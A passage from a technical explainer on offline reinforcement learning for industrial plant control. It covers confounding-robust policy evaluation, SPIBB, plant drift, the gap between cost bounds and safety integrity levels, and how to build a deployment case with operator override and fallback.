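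For a controller that makes one decision per run, Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true extra cost over the baseline is at most this computed worst case plus a sampling error. If the baseline is among the candidates, the computed worst case is never above zero. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logged decisions, but the loss of precision due to Γ does not shrink as n grows. For costs between 0 and 1, a lowest true action probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the sampling error to 0.1 takes more than a million decisions, even before counting a term for the flexibility of the controllers.

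The baseline must also be a rule that uses only recorded data. The operators' own practice doesn't qualify, because they respond to the sound of the pump, which isn't recorded. A policy fitted to imitate them would choose fast feed half the time regardless of the sound. Its cost would be 45, compared with 37 for the operators, so a controller could beat it and still be worse than the operators. To compare a controller with the real operators, it is better to take their average cost directly from the logs and apply the worst-case weights only to the controller. "Always fast" then passes for any Γ up to about 3.6.

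Later methods use the data more efficiently. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends a sharper estimator to comparisons with a baseline, and in its simulations only this method remained robust as the hidden influence grew. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses the same limit Γ and lets the engineer fit the action probabilities with machine learning methods, even ones that converge fairly slowly.

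None of this determines Γ. One way to judge it is to leave a recorded variable, such as bearing temperature, out of the state and see how much the operators' estimated odds change. The engineer then has to decide whether something unrecorded, such as a sound, could matter more. Another is to report the value of Γ at which the conclusion fails, 3.6 in the example, and ask the operators whether their unrecorded knowledge could have been that influential. If it could, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises collecting data that resolves the question. On a plant, that could mean fitting a vibration sensor, or choosing between two feeds by coin flip whenever the operator is content with either. Both take time and improve only the data collected from then on.

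### When every decision carries a little hidden information

Small unlogged influences on operators' choices accumulate over a run. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example in which the actions have no effect. In a version stated in costs, easy days cost 0 and hard days cost 1, whatever operators do, and half the days are easy. Operators choose fast feed 59% of the time on easy days and 41% on hard ones, which corresponds to Γ = 2. After ten decisions, a run with fast feed throughout is 32 times as likely on an easy day as on a hard one. Even with unlimited logs, reweighting therefore gives "always fast" an expected cost of 1/33, or about 0.03, although its true expected cost is 0.5.

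Namkoong and colleagues get usable bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one known decision. This assumption would suit an equipment start-up in which the operator judges the equipment's condition once, at the beginning, and then follows a written procedure. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where unrecorded factors influenced the first prescription of antibiotics with Γ = 5. Their bounds still separated the better policy from the worse one up to Γ = 5.6, while a simple worst-case adjustment of the weights failed to do so at 1.75. Beyond about ten decisions, however, too few logged runs resembled the new policy.

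If hidden information can affect every decision, how long the hidden factor lasts matters. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, first consider a factor drawn afresh at each step, such as a brief disturbance in a supply line. They construct two plants that produce identical logs, yet the same new policy's costs on them differ by 2εH. Here H is the number of decisions, and Γ exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01 and 288 decisions, the difference is 5.8 on a scale of 288, which an owner might tolerate. But the best guarantee they prove for their methods grows as εH², which is 829 even before any constant and so exceeds the scale.

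Several methods compute worst-case costs for factors of this kind. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) covers runs of fixed length, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers plants that run indefinitely. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) also learns policies from such estimates.

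A factor that stays fixed for a whole run, such as the quality of a batch of catalyst, is easier to handle because every row of the run carries some evidence about it. Kausik and colleagues can therefore sort the runs into groups and evaluate the new policy in each group. With enough runs, this recovers the true cost, not just a bound.

### Estimating what the operators would have done

Reweighting and SPIBB (the method that copies the operators where data are thin) need estimates of β's action probabilities when people chose the actions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the obvious estimate, which is the fraction of logged visits to a state in which the operators took each action. If SPIBB with the true probabilities has slack ζ and failure probability δ, their theorem gives SPIBB with estimated ones a slack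 of

ζ + (2c_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

and a failure probability of δ + 2δ′. Here c_max is the largest absolute cost of a step, δ′ is a further failure probability chosen by the engineer, and N is the number of logged runs.

For the plant with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95, c_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.01, 200 logged start-ups give an extra slack of 35.7. Even a controller that incurred the highest possible cost at every step would have a total cost of only 20. Reducing the extra slack to 2, a tenth of that total, takes about 64,000 runs, or 174 years at one a day. Recording the plant more often does not help, because rows from the same run depend on one another. Making SPIBB more cautious does not help either. If it did, as Simão and colleagues observe, an engineer could start with no data, claim that an optimal policy had produced the empty log, and expect a controller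 at least as good as that policy.

The proof uses SPIBB's own theorem to compare the learned controller with the estimated policy, and the extra term to account for the difference between the estimated policy and the real operators. The first step treats the estimated policy as if it had produced the logs, on the grounds that it fits them at least as well as the operators' true policy. The second assumes that fitting the policy to the same logs can only bring it closer to those logs. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof asserts them without derivation.

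In simulations, having to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities did much less harm. On the helicopter problem from the earlier SPIBB tests, with 3,000 logged steps, SPIBB beat the behaviour policy in 93% of 1,000 datasets when it knew the true probabilities and in 58% when a neural network estimated them. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 99% and 97%. SPIBB achieved this despite starting from a poor copy of the behaviour policy. Even with the larger datasets, the neural network's copy scored 1.88 on average, against 2.27 for the behaviour policy itself. In these tests, though, a single fixed policy had produced all the logs, and its actions depended only on recorded variables.

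Plant logs usually mix data from several people and tunings. Suppose one crew always takes the action that the learned controller would take, another never does, and each works half the runs. Averaged over both crews, the probability of agreement is 0.5 at every decision, which gives a matching run of ten decisions a weight of 1,024. But half of all runs match, so the correct weight is 2, and the estimated cost comes out 512 times too high. Estimating the probabilities separately for each crew corrects this. The plant responds in the same way to every crew, so the engineer can still pool the records of its responses, which reduces the amount of data needed.

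### Controllers that remember

A PI controller can respond to the same reading with different actions because its output also depends on accumulated error. For example, when the cooling water is exactly at its set-point of 7 °C, the valve may be 30% open with a clean heat exchanger and 60% open with a fouled one. No sensor measures the fouling, but the controller has compensated for it through the accumulated error. If the logged state contains only the temperature, the valve opening under β appears to vary randomly between 30% and 60%. SPIBB would copy that randomness wherever data are thin, and the water would be too warm on some days and too cold on others.

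The step that fails treats the copied actions as part of the plant, which assumes that the learned controller will take them in the same circumstances as the old one did. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, restore this step by adding the controller's memory to the state. They then run SPIBB on pairs of a memory value and an observation, and the new controller keeps the old one's memory and memory-update rule. They had to assume that the old controller is known, that the logs include its memory, and that a limited stretch of history contains everything relevant about the plant. In their experiments, the method also improved on the old controller in problems where the last assumption was false.

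Adding memory to the state makes the table larger. Dividing the accumulated error into ten ranges turns 25 states into 250, so the same number of visits per state–action pair requires ten times as many records. Remembering the last two of 25 possible observations requires 26² = 676 memory values and gives 16,900 states. For a PI loop, an engineer can often reconstruct the accumulated error from the logged temperatures, provided the historian also kept the tunings and the times when the valve was at its limit. Under the new controller, the accumulated error may still take values that never occurred in the logs, as it did in the reactor study of Chan and colleagues.

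An operator's memory of last week's leak cannot be recovered this way. If the plant has an unrecorded condition that persists and changes during a run, the bounds can fail even when the operators ignored it. Kausik and colleagues prove that a standard method of estimating costs from logs can then be wrong by an amount proportional to the length of the run, even with unlimited data and Γ = 1. Limiting the hidden influence on the operators does not prevent this error, because they were not influenced. The error arises because the same logged state leads to different futures depending on what happened earlier.

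### Runs that never reached the log

Someone may have deleted the runs that ended in an emergency shutdown, or trip, because they looked like bad data. Suppose that, without a trip, a fast ramp to full load costs 90 and a gentle one costs 100. A run that trips costs 1,000, and 5% of fast ramps and 1% of gentle ones trip. The true averages are 135.5 and 109, but with the trips deleted, the logged averages are 90 and 100. Confidence limits computed from such a log are accurate only for the average cost of runs that did not trip.

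Deleting rows with manual overrides has a similar effect. The remaining rows show the automatic action only when nobody felt a need to intervene, and the log may not record what made the operators intervene. It is better to keep the override rows and treat each override as an action of β.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies records that break off partway through a run and never resume. If the chance of breaking off depends only on earlier recorded data, the usual estimates remain correct. This would be true of a logger that drops out more often at high load, provided the load is recorded. If the chance also depends on the unseen next state or cost, the estimates can be biased. The paper's example is intensive care, where patients who died had shorter records and more severe organ failure than survivors, so ignoring the missing data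 makes the outcomes look better than they were.

Their repair weights each surviving record by the inverse of its chance of being kept. If the historian keeps only one in five records from the minutes before a trip, each of them counts five times. But that chance may depend on the missing cost itself, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found the chance impossible to identify in that case without an additional variable. On a plant, this variable might be a laboratory sample that reflects how the run went but has no influence on whether the historian kept the run's record. Reweighting cannot make up for missing records if the historian kept none from before trips.

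When whole runs are missing, knowing how many is enough to compute a worst-case bound. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and 30 of 1,000 runs are missing. The other 970 give an average cost of 0.30 for the operators and a reweighted average saving, 1 − C, of 0.80 for the learned controller. Counting each missing run as a saving of zero lowers the controller's average saving to 0.776, so its cost is at most 0.224, apart from sampling error. This holds whatever weights the missing runs would have had, because a weighted saving cannot be negative. For the operators, the cautious assumption is that the missing runs had zero cost, which lowers their average cost to 0.291. These assumptions reduce the apparent improvement from 0.10 to 0.067.

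### A plant that changes after the logs end

Heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and maintenance crews replace valves. A bound proved for the plant in the logs then needs an allowance for the difference. Let ε be the largest change, for any state and action, in the probability of any set of next states. This is called the total-variation distance. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, show that a policy's expected cost changes by at most

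2γ · c_max · ε / (1 − γ)².

The formula has two factors of 1/(1 − γ). One comes from adding up costs over the effective horizon. The other arises because a change at one step affects which states the plant visits later.

With γ = 0.95, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 7.6, and the maximum total cost is 20. The change could make the learned controller worse and the operators' old practice better, so the comparison between them needs twice this allowance, 15.2. A change of one percentage point in the probabilities could therefore shift the comparison by up to about three quarters of the maximum total cost.

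Part of this is avoidable. Hossain and colleagues' formula allows for negative costs, and restricting costs to between 0 and 1 halves it to 3.8. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also correct for the fact that the old and new plants cannot drift apart by more than 100%. If the cost of each state and action stays the same, their limit for the same ε is

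1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 20 − 16.8 = 3.2,

or 6.4 for a comparison of two policies.

The limit of 3.2 cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The old plant stays forever in a state with zero cost. The new plant has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that costs 1 at every step from then on, like an exchanger that fouls and is never cleaned. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from fitting models differently, not from sharper analysis. At γ = 0.99, or about eight hours of five-minute steps, the tight limit is 50 on a scale of 100, and a comparison of two policies could be off by nearly the whole scale.

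An engineer can reduce the problem by using only recent logs, but the bound also needs a lot of data. SPIBB's theorem required as many samples of one action in one state as a plant would log in 62 years at one per minute, and most plants are overhauled far more often than that. The engineer can also enlarge the uncertainty set to include the changes considered possible. This can loosen the bound much less than a uniform ε would, for example if only one exchanger is known to foul. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) handles both a changed plant and operator knowledge missing from the logs by scoring each policy on the worst of the models that remain plausible.

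### Which premises the logs can test

The estimated action probabilities are the easiest to check. An engineer can compare them with the operators' choices in runs left out of the fit. Importance weights should also average 1 over all logged runs. In the example with two crews they average 512, which exposes the mistake. But this check cannot detect hidden knowledge. In the example with the rattling pump, the weights average exactly 1 even though the estimated cost of fast feed is 26 instead of 50.

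Kallus and Zhou call the absence of hidden influences fundamentally unverifiable, because a log never contains the outcome of an action that the operators did not take. A plant with a hidden influence and a plant without one can produce identical logs, so collecting more logs of the same kind cannot provide evidence of whether a hidden influence exists. Interviews with operators or a trial with randomised actions can.

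An engineer can test for memory by adding earlier readings or the accumulated error to the logged state. If this makes the next action or the next state easier to predict, the logged state was incomplete. If it makes no difference, the engineer has ruled out only the kinds of memory included in the test.

Missing runs often leave traces, such as gaps in batch numbers or production that no logged run accounts for. But Wang and colleagues point out that the observed data alone are not enough to determine whether a run's absence depended on its unseen outcome, so someone who knows how the plant keeps its records has to judge.

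An engineer can test for past changes in the plant by comparing older and newer logs, though detecting small changes takes a lot of data. To estimate a change in a probability near 50% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 19,000 independent visits to the same state and action in each period. Even a plant that has been stable for ten years may change after its next overhaul, so the allowance for future drift has to be based on knowledge of the equipment.

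## Why a true cost bound is not a safety guarantee

If every premise of a cost bound holds, and the logs are not the unlucky sample that δ allows for, the learned controller's expected cost is at most J(β) + ζ. The controller could still hurt people far more often than the operators did, because serious harm may add very little or nothing to expected cost.

### Accidents that vanish in an average

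Suppose one in a million of the operators' runs ends in an explosion, and engineers assign an explosion the cost of 1,000 normal runs. Explosions then add 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%, to the expected cost. A bound with 5% slack would still hold if explosions became 51 times as frequent under the controller.

A trial would probably not reveal the change. The earlier controller, which had one disastrous shift in 200, would almost certainly have at least one within a few years of daily shifts. A controller that causes 51 explosions per million daily runs has an 83% chance of running for ten years without one.

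Engineers could assign a higher cost to the explosion, but statistical bounds widen as the largest possible cost increases. The direct trial needed 150 runs when no run could cost more than 1. If a run could cost 1,000, the trial would need 150 million runs for the same margin.

Discounting also hides late harm. At γ = 0.99, the last five-minute step of a day has a weight of only 5.6%. If a controller's repeated actions corrode a pipe that bursts a month later, the burst has practically no weight.

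A per-episode bound handles rare accidents better, provided the cost includes them. If a normal run costs 1 and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.1, which rules out an explosion in any run where the reference controller would have avoided one. But the anytime filter of Yang and colleagues requires a finite L_c, the most that a step's cost can change per unit of change in the state. A cost that jumps from 1 to 1,000 when a vessel bursts has no finite L_c. Engineers could replace the jump with a steep slope near the pressure limit. If that raised L_c from 1 to 100 in the earlier example, the permitted deviation from the reference would fall from 1.75 to 0.0175.

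### Hazards that the cost omits

A cost bound does not limit harm that the cost function leaves out. Luo and colleagues' cost function for chiller plants measured the energy used in five minutes, so a bound on that cost would not limit the number of refrigerant leaks.

Even a cost designed with safety in mind can omit the main hazard. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a polymerisation reactor in which the reaction can run away, heating itself faster than the coolant can remove the heat. They defined the cost of a step as the distance of the polymer concentration from its set-point, in kg/m³, plus the distance of the temperature from its set-point, in kelvin. The reward that trains the controller includes a penalty of 1,000 for thermal runaway, but the cost has no term for it.

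During a start-up the temperature set-point is 350 K, and runaway begins at about 365 K. A step at 365 K with the polymer concentration exactly at its set-point therefore costs 15. This is much less than the cost of the first step of every start-up, which is about 100 because the concentration starts at zero and its set-point is 100.

### Savings that pay for harm

A single total also lets a controller offset danger with good performance elsewhere. In the reactor, skipping one half-hour step at a concentration of 60 saves 40 units, more than the 30 units that two steps at 365 K add.

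The same trade can happen across runs. Suppose a learned controller cuts energy cost by 9%, as Luo and colleagues' controller did at one site, and each explosion again costs as much as 1,000 normal runs. Explosions could then rise from 1 to 91 per million runs with no change in expected cost. If the bound allows 5% slack, they could rise to 141. Separate bounds on energy and accidents would prevent this, but the accident bound would need far more data.

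### The operators' own risk

Even a separate accident bound with no slack would allow the learned controller as many accidents as the operators had. In Chan and colleagues' reactor study, 4 of the 100 logged start-ups failed, so a controller could fail 4% of the time and still be no worse than past practice. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to SPIBB, which is only as safe as the operators wherever it copies them.

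Nor do the logs show precisely how safe the operators were. Ten years of continuous running is 87,600 hours. If no accident happened in that time, and accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

−ln(0.05) / 87,600 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or 3.4 in 100,000. A single accident would raise the limit to 5.4 in 100,000.

For comparison, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 sets target failure rates for automatic safety functions at four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 1 is the least demanding. For a function that works continuously, the dangerous failure rate equals the hazard rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. We can therefore compare it directly with the accident rate. The last column shows how long a plant would have to run without an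 accident to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that its accident rate is below the upper end of each level's band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Accident-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 |

Ten accident-free years are therefore not enough to demonstrate even SIL 1. The standard has different bands for functions that act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The weakest of these bands allows at most one dangerous failure per 10 demands, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. Demonstrating that rate takes 29 successful shutdowns in a row, or 29 years at one shutdown a year.

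Ordinary controllers do not usually have to meet these targets, because independent protection systems back them up. The comparison shows only how little an uneventful record can prove. The record proves even less about a learned controller, which did not produce it. If only 1 run in 1,024 matches what the controller would have done, as in the earlier ten-decision example, ten years of logs contain about 86 hours of relevant operation, and the upper limit on the accident rate is 3.5 per 100 hours.

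Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes how engineers show that safety equipment has a low failure rate by adding up the failure rates of all the components in the chain. Manufacturers can estimate those rates from large numbers of identical relays and valves. But a learned controller's dangerous mistakes come from choosing badly in particular states, and there are no published failure rates for those choices.

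### Removing risky actions

Some researchers therefore add a separate safety claim to the cost bound. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* combines SPIBB with a shield. Engineers list the unsafe states, such as an emergency trip, and the target states, such as full load. The shield limits the risk of failing to reach a target state before any unsafe one, and the chance of success is called the reach-avoid probability.

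1. Estimate the probability of each possible transition from the logs and put an interval around it. After N visits to a state–action pair, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ_T)/2N) to each side, where δ_T is the total failure probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. Score each action by the lowest reach-avoid probability that the intervals permit, assuming the safest available actions afterwards.
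3. Remove every action whose score is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the largest acceptable risk.
4. Take the probability that the operators gave to the removed actions and share it equally among the remaining ones.
5. Run SPIBB with this altered policy as the baseline, using only the remaining actions.

Suppose a fast ramp during a start-up has a 1–5% chance of causing a trip and an 80–95% chance of reaching full load. Otherwise the plant enters a holding state, from which the worst-case chance of success is 90%. The worst combination is 5% trips, 80% full load and 15% holding, so the score is 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.935. The shield keeps this action if θ = 0.1 and removes it if θ = 0.05.

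With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining action has a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − θ if the safest actions follow it. This guarantee requires the engineers to know all the unsafe states and which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If nobody realised that a blocked vent could take the plant from normal running to overpressure, the model gives that transition a probability of zero. The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one acceptable action. Where none exists, the practical version allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good.

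However, the policy that SPIBB returns may not follow a risky action with the safest ones. The shield checks each decision without counting the risk already taken, a simplification the paper makes to keep the calculation manageable. With θ = 0.01, the controller could take an action with a 0.9% chance of an immediate trip at every step, as long as a completely safe route remained afterwards. Over 100 steps, the chance of a trip would be about 60%.

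The cost bound also now compares the learned controller with the altered baseline rather than with the operators' original behaviour. If the operators' cost is 100 and removing their risky actions raises it to 104, the controller only has to roughly match 104.

In tests on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, shielding helped most when data were scarce, improving both the average score and the average of the worst 1% of runs. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed similarly. In the largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better on average than the unshielded runs did overall, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded methods with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

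The paper's main test of safety is whether a policy's average reward is negative, since only unsafe states have negative rewards. But a positive average does not show that a policy is safe. If reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into a hole loses 1, a policy that falls in 10% of runs and reaches the goal in the rest averages 0.8. The successes offset the falls, which is the same problem that makes a single cost total unreliable.

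The acceptable risk θ was also large by industrial standards, at 0.2 in three of the problems and 0.01 in Pac-Man. For a plant with 25 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each state–action pair, 100 visits to a pair give an interval of ±0.21 on each transition probability at δ = 0.1. Narrowing the interval to ±10⁻⁶ would take 4.5 trillion visits. For a transition that never occurred in the logs, an exact formula would reduce this to 8.3 million visits, which is still 16 years of one-minute records for a single pair.

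### States with no way back

A reactor can be below its temperature limit but already too hot to cool before it exceeds that limit. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses logs to estimate the states from which a controller can avoid violations indefinitely.

The calculation starts with every state that is acceptable now. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead to a state in the set. The first round removes states where a violation is unavoidable at the next step, the second removes states where it is unavoidable within two steps, and so on. Logs don't record what every action would do, so the practical version checks whether the operators' actions kept the plant in the set often enough.

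Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. Suppose that in each of a group of safe states, at least 10% of the time, operators chose an action that kept the plant within the group, and that the estimates of these frequencies are accurate to within two percentage points. Any threshold above 2% and up to 8% then keeps all of those states and admits no state from which a violation is unavoidable. But the theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If random disturbances give every action even a tiny chance of causing an accident, no state is safe indefinitely, and the exact calculation leaves no states.

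While the controller runs, the method uses a learned score to check each proposed action and evaluates other candidates if the action fails the check. This kept the average cost within its limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. That is encouraging, but the average does not show how many runs contained a violation.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider logs that don't record safety cost. They assume only that someone can judge which of two short clips looks safer and whether the total cost of each of 200 sampled runs exceeded a budget. They train a scoring function on the comparisons, keep the highest-scoring runs and fit a controller that imitates them.

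The method uses the 200 judgments to certify the selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, it does not certify a selection in which more than a fraction α of the runs went over budget. Haroon and Fleming mostly use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, so a quarter of the runs in a certified training set may still be unsafe.

The test begins with the top 15% of runs, which will include about 30 of the 200 judged runs. If a quarter of a large selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among 30 would be 9.8%, so finding four or fewer is enough to certify the selection at δ = 0.1. The method then tries larger selections and stops at the first failure. If even the top 15% fails, the method returns no certificate and uses a cautious, uncertified selection instead.

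The certificate describes the data and does not bound the cost of the resulting controller. Distribution shift can compound an imitator's small errors. Haroon and Fleming give a standard bound on the extra cost, 2T²·c_max·ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error in the imitator's action probabilities. With T = 1,000, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 2,000, although no run can cost more than 1,000.

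The method certified its selection on four of 15 simulated tasks, and the controllers for those four stayed within budget on average. On three of the other 11, the average cost was over budget. One of these was a swimming robot, whose controller averaged 58.9 against a budget of 20 even though only 14.5% of its uncertified training set was unsafe. Cleaner data might not have fixed this, because controllers that imitated only runs known to be within budget also went over it on three tasks, including the swimming robot.

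Individual runs went over budget much more often than the averages suggest. Pooling all tasks, Haroon and Fleming put a 90% upper limit of 22.4% on the share of runs over budget. The corresponding figure was 62.7% for controllers that imitated all logged runs and 24.3% for those that imitated only the within-budget runs.

They then ran each trained controller for 2,000 fresh episodes to bound its expected cost directly. All five training repetitions passed on 10 of the 15 tasks. On one of these, the navigation task PointGoal2, the expected cost was provably at most 24.0 against a budget of 25, but the upper limit on the share of runs over budget was 31.8%, so the bound on the average did not rule out frequent overruns.

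The same tests also found failures that were not apparent from the data. On a task called PointCircle1, three of the five repetitions had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1, over the budget of 25. The size and purity of the training sets would have been little help in identifying those two beforehand. Finding them required running the controllers, and at one run a day, 2,000 episodes would take five and a half years.

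### Correcting actions as the plant runs

Durkin and colleagues try to make a controller safer after training by adjusting each action before it reaches the reactor. A neural network learns to predict the set-point error from the measurements and the action. At each step, the correction moves the proposed action a little in the direction that lowers the predicted error. For example, if the controller proposes raising the coolant temperature by 1 K and the predicted error grows by 2 units per extra kelvin, a correction with a step size of 0.1 reduces the rise to 0.8 K.

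The network is convex in the action, so the predicted error has no false low points where the correction could get stuck. A small enough step downhill always lowers the predicted error, but it may not lower the actual error if the prediction is inaccurate, and convexity made the prediction less accurate. On the switch to a denser polymer grade, the convex network explained 73% of the variation in cost, compared with 99% for an ordinary network. The two networks often gave opposite directions for changing the coolant temperature, so one of them must have been wrong in those cases.

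The convex network nevertheless gave better control in simulation. The table shows average scores over 100 runs per scenario, where 0 is the worst logged run under PI control and 100 is the best. Implicit Q-learning is an offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the logs.

| Controller | Start-up | Change to lower density | Change to higher density |
|---|---|---|---|
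| Logged PI control | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Correction greatly improved the imitator but had little effect on the stronger controller's average score. During start-ups, it slightly lowered that controller's average but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, which is probably the more useful result for safety.

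Durkin and colleagues compare the learned cost to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that engineers use to prove stability by showing that it always decreases as the plant runs. They did not train the network to make the cost always decrease, and they do not prove that it does. The correction also enforces no temperature limit. It lowers the predicted sum of two errors, so it could make the reactor hotter if that improved the polymer concentration enough. They suggest that the cost could include violations of pressure or temperature limits, which would at least steer the correction away from them.

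They report that the corrected imitator stayed within safe operating limits in every run of the scenario that changes to higher density. That change lowers the temperature set-point, so runaway is less of a danger than in the other two scenarios. The 100 runs total 10,000 simulated hours. Even if we count them all as independent evidence, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe events is 3 per 10,000 hours, which is 30 times the upper end of the SIL 1 band.

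## Using a bound as evidence before deployment

Before switching on a learned controller, a plant's owner needs one argument about cost and another about safety. A cost bound can provide much of the first. The second is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a claim, such as "no action of the controller can freeze the chiller", into smaller claims and supports each with something an inspector can examine, such as a test record. Structuring the cost argument the same way makes clear which premises the bound needs and who has checked them.

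### A claim small enough to prove

A bound for a controller that makes hundreds of decisions a day requires far more records than any plant has, so a real plant could obtain one only for a much smaller change. Suppose the operators of a chilled-water plant set its water temperature each morning to either 6 or 7.5 °C and keep it there all day. They consider both settings acceptable on days of moderate load, and on 750 such days they choose between them at random with equal probability. The plant uses 800 kWh a day on average.

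Engineers use the first 150 days to fit a learned controller, which picks one of the two temperatures from the weather forecast. They also fit a prediction f of the day's energy use, based on the weather alone. They then use the other 600 days to test the controller once. The claim they hope to support is an expected-cost bound:

On days of moderate load, the learned controller's expected energy use is at most 8 kWh a day above that of past practice, with 95% confidence.

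Each episode is one day with one decision, so the importance weight W is 2 if the random number chose the controller's temperature and 0 otherwise. If C is the day's energy use, the engineers calculate

X = (W − 1)(C − f)

for each test day. The average of X estimates J(π) − J(β). Subtracting f does not change what it estimates, because the random number has nothing to do with the weather, but it removes most of the variation between hot and cool days.

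Say X averages −16 kWh with a standard deviation of 60. The ratings of the equipment keep a day's use between 400 and 1,200 kWh, and the engineers restrict f to between 600 and 1,000, so X always lies between −600 and 600. At δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a margin of

√(2 × 60² × ln 40 / 600) + 7 × 1,200 × ln 40 / (3 × 599) ≈ 6.7 + 17.2 ≈ 24 kWh.

Adding this to the average of −16 kWh gives a slack of 8 kWh, or 1% of average use. With 1,000 test days and the same average of −16 kWh, the upper limit would fall just below zero and prove a very small saving.

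Past practice here means the random choice. If the operators used to choose 6 °C every day, the engineers should compare the controller with that rule instead. They can use the same records, but the margin is wider.

### Premises, checks and the return of control

Calculating the bound takes minutes, and most of the work is checking its premises. The following table lists each premise, how to check it, and what has to continue once the controller is running.

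| Premise | Check before the start | After the start |
|---|---|---|
| The random number gave each temperature a probability of ½ | Inspect the program and count the choices; 276 to 324 of each in 600 days would be normal | Nothing further |
| The records include every test day | Match the dates with the electricity meter | Keep recording overrides and failures |
| Nobody used the test days to choose the controller | One team holds the test days until another has frozen the controller | Test any refitted controller again |
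| One day's choice barely affects the next day's energy use | See whether yesterday's temperature predicts today's excess over f | Repeat on longer runs of one temperature |
| The plant responds as it did in the records | Compare the first and last 300 test days | Return control after an overhaul |

The second premise needs some care because an operator may have overruled the random assignment on a day when the building felt warm. Dropping that day would bias the test, so the engineers keep it and classify it by its original assignment. The bound then applies to the learned controller together with the operators' overrides, so the operators must keep the right to overrule the controller.

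After the learned controller starts, the plant still runs under the old practice on one day in five, chosen at random. Over a year this gives 292 days under the learned controller and 73 under the old practice, enough to measure the difference in energy use to within about 13 kWh. If energy use rises on both kinds of day, the likely cause is the plant, perhaps a fouled heat exchanger.

A second, faster check returns control to the old practice if energy use over 30 days averages more than 40 kWh a day above f. If the controller used 8 kWh a day more than f, the check would raise a false alarm in about 0.2% of 30-day periods. If it used 60 kWh a day more, the check would catch it within the first 30 days 97% of the time. Both figures assume that the daily errors are independent and roughly normal.

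Control also returns at once if the load leaves the moderate range, a sensor fails, a protective device trips or an operator asks for it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries, recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to a system without AI. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill of running equipment without it. The old practice is a useful fallback only if people still know how to carry it out, which is another reason to keep using it one day in five.

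### Hazards belong to the interlocks

A chilled-water plant can hurt people and destroy equipment in ways that barely show on the energy meter. If the water stops flowing, it can freeze inside the chiller and burst the tubes. Refrigerant can leak into the plant room, or its pressure can rise too high. Plants protect against such events with interlocks, devices that override the controller by stopping equipment or blocking a command when a measurement passes a limit. A flow switch stops the chiller when the water stops moving, and a pressure switch stops the compressor when the refrigerant pressure gets too high.

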